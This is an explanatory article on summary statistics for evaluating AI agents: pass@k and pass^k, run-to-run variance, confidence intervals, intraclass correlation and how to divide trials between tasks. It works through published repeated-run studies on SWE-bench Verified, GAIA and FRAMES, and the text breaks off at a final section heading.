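# Summary statistics for evaluating AI agents: mean, median, pass rates and reliability over repeated trials

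## What is measured: tasks, trials, scores and summaries

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps to complete a task. It reads files or web pages, calls tools and looks at the results, continuing until it stops or its budget runs out. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, prompts and loop. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method for scoring the results. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task is a reported issue from a popular Python project. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. The grader, which is the code, model or person that scores the work, usually gives little weight to the agent's own account. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the grader checks the database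 for the reservation.

A trial is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, and a run of the benchmark is one trial on every task. The grader returns a pass or fail, or a graded score such as the share of checks that the work satisfies. A success threshold converts a graded score into a pass or fail. The score measures the model and the scaffold together. A measurement textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats each pairing of the two as a separate subject, because the scaffold's search strategy, tool use and error recovery contribute a good deal to performance.

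### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that serves the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent may look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) or deny the request (0.019). More than a third of trials would therefore take an action other than the most likely one. An agent that escalates then reads a different reply from one that looks up the order, and its next step depends on that reply, so a difference of one token can lead to a different outcome.

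A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the order lookup to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.453. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so every run should be the same.

In practice it does not, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this varying load the main reason why nearly all model services give differing outputs. The differences are in the last digits, but they can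 change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, two configurations were identical up to the end of the first attempt and both ran at temperature 0, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed under one and failed under the other.

The environment can also change between trials. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that web agents encounter slow pages, timeouts and server errors. Live sites also change their content. Computing resources can affect scores too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model with the same scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with unlimited computing resources than under the strictest limits. Changing the limits changes the conditions rather than repeating the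 trial, but an outsider comparing two published scores often cannot tell whether the conditions differed.

An agent's score on the same task can vary between runs even when the starting environment is identical. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, resets its applications to the same state before each run, yet one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679.

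Even the grader can add noise. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores agents on how much faster they make programs run. When its developers re-judged finished submissions without changing them, ten switched between correct and incorrect. Re-judging accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, but that estimate is very uncertain because there were only three runs.

### The grid

The results of repeated runs fit in a grid, with a row for each task, a column for each trial and a score in each cell. Each column is one run of the benchmark. The invented grid below has four tasks and five trials, graded from 0 to 100, with a success threshold of 60.

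| Task | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Mean | Median | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 80 | 30 | 90 | 58 | 70 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 0 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 1 of 5 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 44 | 40 | 0 of 5 |
| Mean of the run | 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 42.5 | 60 | 53 | | |
| Median of the run | 55 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 65 | | | |

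Real grids also mix steady and unsteady rows. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one configuration five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other sixteen passed in some runs and failed in others.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. The median is the middle score when the scores are sorted, or the midpoint of the two middle scores if there is an even number of them. The success rate is the share of trials that score at or above the threshold. It equals the mean of the grid when each success is recorded as 1 and each failure as 0. Here it is 9 out of 20, or 45%.

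Reducing the twenty cells to one number takes two summaries, one over the trials at each task and another over the tasks. According to *Scoring Metrics*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's evaluation software, Inspect, first reduces the trials at each task to a single score, by default their mean, and then computes statistics over the tasks. Users can replace the mean with the median, the maximum or several other summaries.

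For the mean the order makes no difference as long as every task has the same number of trials. Averaging the rows first, the columns first or all twenty cells at once gives 53. With a median it does matter:

- The median of each task's trials, and then the median of those four numbers, is 55.
- The median of each run, and then the median of those five numbers, is 60.
- The median of all twenty cells together is 50.

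Each of these is valid. The first describes a typical task on a typical trial, and the second describes a typical run of the whole benchmark. If a report gives "the median score" without stating the order of aggregation, readers can't tell which one was calculated.

The same problem occurs with thresholds. The Inspect documentation includes a sample pass-rate metric that counts scores at or above a threshold. Under the default settings, such a metric is computed from each task's mean, not from individual trials. On this grid, only task A has a mean of 60 or more, so the metric would be 25%, although 45% of trials succeeded.

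### What a user may want to know

The choice of summary depends on what somebody means to do with the agent. Four names recur in the literature. Pass@1 is the probability that a single trial succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k trials at a task succeed, again averaged over tasks. Best-of-k is the expected highest score among k trials, for tasks with graded scores. Applied to the five trials in the grid, they come out like this:

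| Question | Summary | Value on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the agent do on average? | Mean score; pass@1 | 53; 45% |
| How does a typical run go? | Median of the run medians | 60 |
| How good is the best of five tries? | Best-of-5; pass@5 | 77.5; 75% |
| Does it succeed every time? | Pass^5 | 25% |
| How badly can it go? | Lowest of five scores, averaged over tasks | 35 |

The same twenty cells support both "succeeds on three tasks out of four" and "succeeds on one task out of four". A programmer who can test five candidate patches and keep one that works cares about the 75%. For a company whose customers each get one try and all expect the same service, the 25% is closer to the relevant figure. The gap widens quickly as k grows. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on a task succeeds in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time. The lowest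 observed score can fall but never rise as trials are added, so a worst case from five trials is not comparable with one from fifty.

### The quantity and the estimate

All the values in that table are estimates. Behind each row of the grid stands a quantity that nobody observes directly: the probability that this agent, under these conditions, succeeds at this task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write ρ for that true probability and p for the observed share of successes, and the two can lie far apart. Task C succeeded once in five trials. An agent that really succeeds half the time would manage one success or none in about 19% of such sets of five. Task D never succeeded, but a task with a true success probability of 20% produces five straight failures about a third of the time. (The graded scores help here. Task D's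 scores never left the range from 40 to 50, which makes a hidden 20% chance of reaching 60 less plausible than the bare count of failures would.)

With one trial per task, the observed pass rate for each task can only be 0 or 1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers still compute the pass@1 they publish from a single trial per task.

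*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) calls a score "a draw" from the distribution of possible runs. In the paper, the developers of a financial research agent ran it seven times, unchanged, on the same 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of the 149 grading criteria, a spread of twelve percentage points. Their automated improvement loop could accept a change to the agent because of a one-point gain in a single run, a rule that will let through a fair number of changes that have no effect.

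### How far off an estimate may be

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. It is calculated by squaring each score's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root. Task B's five scores have a standard deviation of 31 and task D's have one of 5.5, so a single trial estimates the mean much more accurately for task D than for task B. The same calculation on the five run means gives the run-to-run standard deviation, 6.9 points.

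The standard error is the expected size of the chance error in an estimate. For the mean of n independent scores, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n, which is 13.9 for task B and 2.4 for task D. Running more trials reduces the standard error, and quadrupling the number of trials halves it. The standard deviation stays roughly the same, because more trials do not make the agent's scores less variable.

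Under the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. If someone repeated the whole evaluation many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, and two overlapping intervals do not show that two agents perform equally well. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists both of these inferences among the common misreadings.

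### These tasks, or tasks like them

The standard error of the grid's overall mean of 53 has two defensible values, which differ by a factor of three.

Suppose first that only tasks A to D matter. Then the only source of error is the limited number of trials, five per task. Squaring the four tasks' standard errors, adding them, taking the square root and dividing by four gives a standard error of 4.9 for the mean, and an interval from about 43 to 63. With more trials per task, both would shrink toward zero.

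Now suppose that the four tasks are a sample from a larger population of similar tasks, which is how *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes to treat a benchmark. Four other tasks might have been easier or harder, so the relevant spread is that of the four task means (90, 58, 20 and 44), whose standard deviation is 29.2. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 14.6 and an interval from about 24 to 82. Even that is too narrow, because the factor of 1.96 assumes a large sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Inspect's default interval uses a larger factor when there are few tasks, and for these four it would run from about 6 to nearly 100.

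*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For M tasks with N trials each, Milletarì and Kundu give the squared standard error for the wider population as

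(τ² + σ²/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks and σ² is the average variance between trials at one task. Extra trials reduce only the second term. Extra tasks reduce both.

Treating every cell of the grid above as an independent observation gives a standard error of 7.3, which is too large for the four tasks themselves and too small for the population of tasks. The discrepancy grows with the number of trials. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 trials each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 2.5 percentage points treating cells as independent and 7.3 using the correct calculation for new tasks.

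Repeating a benchmark many times does not expose this second kind of uncertainty, since the tasks never change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions and two models whose answers never vary between runs, one right on 50 and the other on 52. Every rerun reproduces the two-question lead exactly. But drawing a fresh set of 100 questions would shift each model's count by about five in either direction, so the lead is weak evidence that the second model is better. *EvoWeb* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 32 web applications, notes that its standard deviations over three runs do not include variation from the choice of applications.

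Wang acknowledges that uncertainty about the fixed tasks is sometimes all that matters, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public or a list of important open problems. Most users of a benchmark want to know how an agent will do on work it has not yet seen, so the wider interval is more appropriate for them. That interval still rests on the assumption that the tasks are independent draws from the unseen work. If the benchmark's tasks misrepresent that work, running more trials will not correct the problem.

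## One run or ten: coding agents on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm measured how much a coding agent's score varies across repeated runs of the same agent. They ran each agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, instead of the usual once.

The researchers chose three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They tested each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, so they could be sure that no model had been trained on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers had used it to train their model. The researchers ran each pairing at the temperature recommended by the model's developers and at temperature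 0, for a total of twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks, which gave 60,000 trials.

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs lay between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The run-to-run standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5. Three of the twelve configurations looked like this:

| Agent | Temperature | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest run | Highest run |
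|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% | 32.4% |

A single run of the first agent could have produced a published score of 21.4% or 26.4%. Because the agent's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs of the unchanged agent has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The second run will score at least 2 points higher than the first about one time in six, and at least 3 points higher about one time in thirteen. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be this kind of noise.

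### Temperature 0 does not help

These results are good evidence that setting the temperature to 0 does not make scores stable. In four of the six model-scaffold pairings, the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the suggested temperature, and in the other two it was the same. This is weak evidence that temperature 0 increases variation, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

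Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, saw the same with newer models. They ran MiniMax-M3 three times on the same 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, at temperature 0 and in a simple scaffold. It solved 78%, 71.5% and 76% of them.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also lower an agent's score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 hardly changed (63.5% and 63.8% in nano-agent). So a developer who picks temperature 0 to get repeatable results may be measuring a much weaker agent, with as much noise as before.

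### How two runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues compared the transcripts of repeated trials token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at the suggested temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd, respectively. The first difference always fell within the first 1% of the transcript, and every later step built on it.

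One example is a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django has a class called Paginator that splits a long list into pages, and the task was to let programmers loop over those pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice in nano-agent at temperature 0. The two transcripts were identical for the first 93 tokens. They diverged at the 94th, where the model wrote in one trial that it would "search for the Paginator class" and in the other that it would "check the Django source code".

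In the first trial the agent then searched a single file, whose path it had assumed. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the syntax, so the trial failed. In the second trial the agent searched the whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and found the correct place, and the trial passed.

One example doesn't show how often an early split changes the result. Nearly all repeated trials split early, but most tasks tend to end the same way each time, as the next calculation shows, so many different routes must lead to the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect the effect to grow on longer tasks, where differences have more time to compound, but they leave testing this to future work.

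### Why the score moves less than coin tosses would

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a mean score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Suppose that each of the 500 tasks had the same 34.4% chance of success. The standard deviation of a run would then follow from the binomial formula, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

√(0.344 × 0.656 / 500) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

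The observed figure is smaller because the tasks do not have the same chance of success. Write pᵢ for the true probability of success at task i. The variance of a single trial at that task is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest when pᵢ is one half and zero when pᵢ is 0 or 1. A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the run-to-run variation. If trials at different tasks are independent, the variance of a run's score over N tasks is

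σ² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N² = [p̄(1 − p̄) − V] / N

where p̄ is the average of the pᵢ and V is their variance from task to task. The binomial formula leaves out V. This is the same split of the total variance that Wang uses, into a part between questions and a part within them. Putting in the numbers for this agent gives V = 0.226 − 500 × 0.015², or 0.113. So about half of the variance of a single outcome comes from differences between tasks, and only the other half makes the score move from run to run.

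The estimates for repeated trials are consistent with this. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, in five trials per task, this agent would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time. It would therefore fail all five trials on 47.1% of tasks and have mixed results on 37.4%. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have mixed results on about 87% of them.

(These figures also bear on a number in the paper that is easy to misread. The introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. According to the results section, 24.9 points is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The gap from pass@5 down to pass^5 is wider: 37.4 points for the DeepSWE-preview agent above, and 27.1 for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.)

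The effect can be even stronger for an agent that can't solve most of a benchmark's tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight trials of a small coding agent at each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could contribute to the noise. For a session with four trials per task, the estimated standard deviation was 1.01 points, compared with 1.75 from the binomial formula.

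Even so, runs of the same agent can differ on many individual tasks while the standard deviation of their scores, σ, stays modest. Two trials at task i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and adding this up over all N tasks gives 2N²σ². For 500 tasks and a σ of 1.5 points (0.015), two runs typically disagree on about 112 tasks, more than a fifth of the benchmark, but the gains and losses nearly cancel in the total. A developer who lists the tasks "newly solved" by a new version should therefore expect dozens of them even if that version is no better.

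### How many runs are enough

A comparison needs more runs to detect a smaller difference. Suppose two agents get n runs each and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. Each mean has a standard error of σ/√n. The variances of independent errors add, so the difference between the means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

Under the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. This multiplier is written z_α/2. If the true gain were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gain would fall short of the line half the time. For the test to detect the gain 80% of the time, which is the conventional target for what statisticians call power, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the line. This second multiplier is z_β. The smallest gain δ that the comparison can reliably detect is therefore

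δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) × σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 points and δ at 2 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 4, or 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a 1-point gain takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues give the numbers for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations that they observed:

| Gain to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
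|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs per agent | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Testing at the stricter 1% level raises the number of runs needed from 36 to 53. The paper's ten runs per agent were therefore enough to detect differences of about 2 points, but not smaller ones.

The lower part of the table is optimistic because the formula treats σ as known. One run of each agent gives no estimate of σ, and two runs give a very poor one. Allowing for an estimated σ raises the 9 runs per agent to about 10. The formula also assumes normally distributed scores. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, but with only ten runs each, the test would miss all but large departures. The calculation also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, since every run uses the same 500.

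In the study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost about $0.55 per SWE-bench Verified task with the Sonnet 4.6 model. At that price, confirming a one-point improvement with 36 runs of all 500 tasks for each of two agents would cost about $20,000.

Hu and colleagues were testing changes meant to make coding agents less wasteful. Running every version three times would have cost them about $7,500, so they ran only the unchanged agents three times and each changed agent once. They calculated the standard deviation s of each unchanged agent's three scores and assumed that the changed agent's scores would vary as much. They then accepted a difference only if it exceeded 1.90 × s, which was 1.65 points for Claude Code on the 200 tasks and 6.33 points for MiniMax-M3.

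This rule limits false alarms, but it has less power than the KTH design because a true effect exactly at the threshold would pass only half the time. The value of s is also imprecise. Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs has a relative standard error of about 52%. They checked the assumption of equal noise by running nine of the changed agents three times each. The standard deviations of the success rates were 0.17 to 1.33 times those of the unchanged agents. This gives no sign that the changes added noise, but ratios this rough could also be consistent with a moderate increase.

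Noise is a harder problem for a team that cares about only one task, because it can't average out across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then scored the result on flights the agents never saw. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was larger than the whole spread between the six averages (0.0095). When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By the same kind of power calculation, telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

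### Newer models

The KTH agents solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks on average, in scaffolds that keep the entire conversation. Commercial systems often summarise or trim it, which could make them more or less variable. The 1.5-point figure therefore describes these open-weight models on this benchmark, and anyone planning to compare other agents needs a new estimate of σ.

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, provide recent figures for leading models. They ran seven models five times each on 100 new coding tasks, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. The 95% intervals for run-to-run noise in the five-run averages were between ±0.4 and ±1.9 points. Working backwards, the standard deviation of a single run was between about 0.5 and 2.2 points, so stronger models have not made the problem go away. (The choice of tasks mattered more, with intervals of ±3.3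 to ±5.5.)

The ±0.4 for Claude Fable 5.1 is probably too small. Fable's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that this variability averages out across tasks. But averaging over 100 independent tasks only divides the standard deviation by ten, which leaves about 1.7 points for a single run, more than three times the 0.5 implied by the five totals. The most likely explanation is that the five totals happened to be close together.

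Wang warns about this way of measuring noise, because the standard deviation of a handful of run totals can be quite inaccurate. The results on individual questions give a much better estimate, since five runs of 100 tasks yield only five totals but 500 separate scores. For pass-or-fail tasks, even two runs are enough for a useful estimate. The standard deviation of a run's total is estimated by the square root of half the number of tasks on which the two runs disagree. With 112 disagreements in 500 tasks, that is 7.5 tasks, or 1.5 percentage points.

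In other recent measurements, run-to-run variation differs just as much between models. In *EvoWeb*, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus and Sonnet were only 0.001 apart in the main results, so those results don't show which is better. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran five times on 50 desktop computer tasks and scored 90.8%, give or take 1.8 points. If each task were pass-or-fail with the same chance of success, the binomial formula would give 4.1 points, so here too the tasks must vary widely in difficulty.

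Public leaderboards usually include neither repeated runs nor error bars. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares neighbouring entries in the top thirty of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. It uses McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks on which two agents have the same result and checks whether the rest split between them more unevenly than fair coin flips would explain. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, and the median gap was one task.

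Neighbouring entries typically disagreed on 61 tasks. By the formula above, two runs of one KTH agent, Devstral-2 in nano-agent, would disagree on about 60. This match may be a coincidence, since the leaderboard entries are different and stronger agents. But it suggests that neighbouring entries differ by no more than reruns of one agent might. Liu and colleagues stress that failing to find a difference does not prove that two entries are equally good, and they did find differences between many pairs that were further apart in the ranking.

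### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The formula for n covers only random error. If one agent ran under better conditions than the other, the difference between their averages will include the effect of those conditions as well as the true gain, no matter how many runs there are.

Anthropic tested six resource settings to measure the 6-point effect of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Under the strictest setting, the system killed an agent's container (its isolated working environment) if it even briefly exceeded the memory recommended for the task. Infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8% of trials under this setting. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway.

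Between three times the recommended resources and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use methods that were impossible before. On one task, fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, they run out of memory during the installation, before writing any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The ranking of two models on such a task can therefore depend on the memory limit.

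The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is about the size of the run-to-run standard deviation in the KTH study. With 36 runs of each agent and a σ of 1.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.35 points, so if one of two equally good agents had the extra memory, it would appear to be ahead by more than four standard errors. More runs would shrink the standard error but not the gap, which would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

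Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched the settings. Its engineers also noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Ten runs on one afternoon are affected in a similar way, so they are not fully independent. Spreading them over several days lets at least this part of the error average out.

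The scaffold can affect scores far more than memory does. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and repeated runs in one scaffold would not have revealed the score in the other. Liu and colleagues found a similar range on the leaderboard, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores with nine scaffolds differ by up to 29.8 points. They caution that the teams behind those entries differed in effort as well as in software.

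Faulty tasks are another source of error that repetition can't reduce. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. There was also evidence that leading models had memorised the reference solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, were broken. Such faults can even make a benchmark look more reliable, because a task that always fails or always passes adds nothing to the run-to-run standard deviation. A task whose tests reject every correct solution fails in all ten runs, and a task whose solution the model has memorised may pass in all ten.

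## More tasks or more trials: repeated runs on GAIA and FRAMES

The KTH researchers made their scores more precise by running the same 500 tasks again. An evaluator could instead spend the money on new tasks. The better choice depends on how much of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks and how much from repeated trials of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* by giving agents each question 64 times.

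The researchers used two benchmarks with short answers. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that need reasoning, web searches and other tools. Its validation set has 165 questions in three levels, from tasks of at most five steps (level 1) to tasks of any length (level 3). FRAMES questions require an agent to combine facts from several documents. To save money, the researchers drew 50 of its 824 questions at random. On GAIA, they mainly compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. On FRAMES, they tested eight configurations, some without search. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers. Trials that timed out after 120 seconds counted as failures.

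### Between tasks and within tasks

Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance of the outcomes into a between-task variance σ_b² and a within-task variance σ_w², which Milletarì and Kundu write as τ² and σ². The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task part of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The ICC is 1 when every trial of a given task has the same outcome, and 0 when all tasks are equally hard for the agent and outcomes differ only by chance.

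| Tasks | Agent (with search) | Success rate | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
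| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.496 |

The values in the within-task column follow from the ICC and the between-task variance. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The paper's abstract gives the top of the FRAMES range as 0.71, but its results table lists 0.74 for GPT-4o with search.

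Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent, and they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. The level 3 results show why this is risky. The ICC and the within-task variance both doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Two trials at the same question disagree with probability 2σ_w², which is 9% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more consistent because it nearly always failed. Its ICC was low because almost every question was too hard for it, so its success rate hardly varied between questions.

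The ICC also depends on the mix of tasks. On a random sample of 50 GAIA questions, GPT-4o with search had an ICC of 0.67, more than twice its ICC on level 3 questions alone. The ICC is useful for planning an evaluation but is a poor way to grade an agent.

### How many trials the ICC needs

Mustahsan and colleagues recalculated the ICC with fewer trials. For GPT-5 on level 3 it was 0.686 with two trials per question, 0.658 with four, 0.636 with eight and 0.629 with all 64. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials on levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on level 3.

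Most of this decline probably comes from their formula, which estimates σ_b² by the variance of the observed task means. A mean of T trials contains chance error with variance σ_w²/T, so the estimate is too high by that amount, and the excess shrinks as T grows. With the 64-trial variances, the formula predicts 0.685, 0.659 and 0.643 for two, four and eight trials, almost exactly the published values. The match is looser for GPT-4o on level 3, where the prediction for two trials is 0.48 and the published value is 0.43.

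Subtracting the estimate of σ_w²/T removes the excess. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) do this in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a study of 16 models on 99 LeetCode programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. They estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of the problems and compared it with the value on the other half. The typical error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 using all five runs. So a pilot with two or three trials per task may be enough to estimate the ICC, at least for single-answer coding problems like these.

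### The variance of the mean score

With N randomly drawn tasks and T independent trials at each, Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance of the mean follows in two steps. Averaging the trials at a task divides only the within-task variance by T, so a task mean has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/T. Averaging N independent tasks divides all of this by N:

Var(mean) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NT)

With a budget of B trials in total, NT equals B and the second term is σ_w²/B however the evaluator divides them up. Only the first term depends on the division, and it is smallest when N is as large as possible. Take a between-task variance of 0.15, a within-task variance of 0.08 and 400 trials:

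| Allocation | Standard error for the wider population of tasks | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks × 1 trial | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 tasks × 4 trials | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 tasks × 40 trials | 12.3 | 1.4 |

For 100 tasks and 4 trials, the variance is 0.15/100 + 0.08/400 = 0.0017, so the standard error is 0.041. Mustahsan and colleagues give a similar example in which σ_b² is five times σ_w², and running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a 68% lower standard error than running 10 tasks 40 times each. They call that ratio typical, but it implies an ICC of 0.83, higher than any they measured. The ratio makes little difference to the conclusion, since the reduction in the table is 67%.

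The same formula shows how much repeated trials can reduce the standard error on a given set of tasks. Going from one trial per task to infinitely many reduces the variance from (σ_b² + σ_w²)/N to σ_b²/N, so the standard error falls by at most 1 − √ρ. This maximum reduction is 12% for GPT-5 on GAIA level 1 and 45% for GPT-4o on level 3. Zhou and colleagues found a maximum of 14% for their median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, their models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. They ran most models at a temperature of 0.3, and the maximum reduction could be larger at the temperatures many agents use.

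### When extra trials are the better purchase

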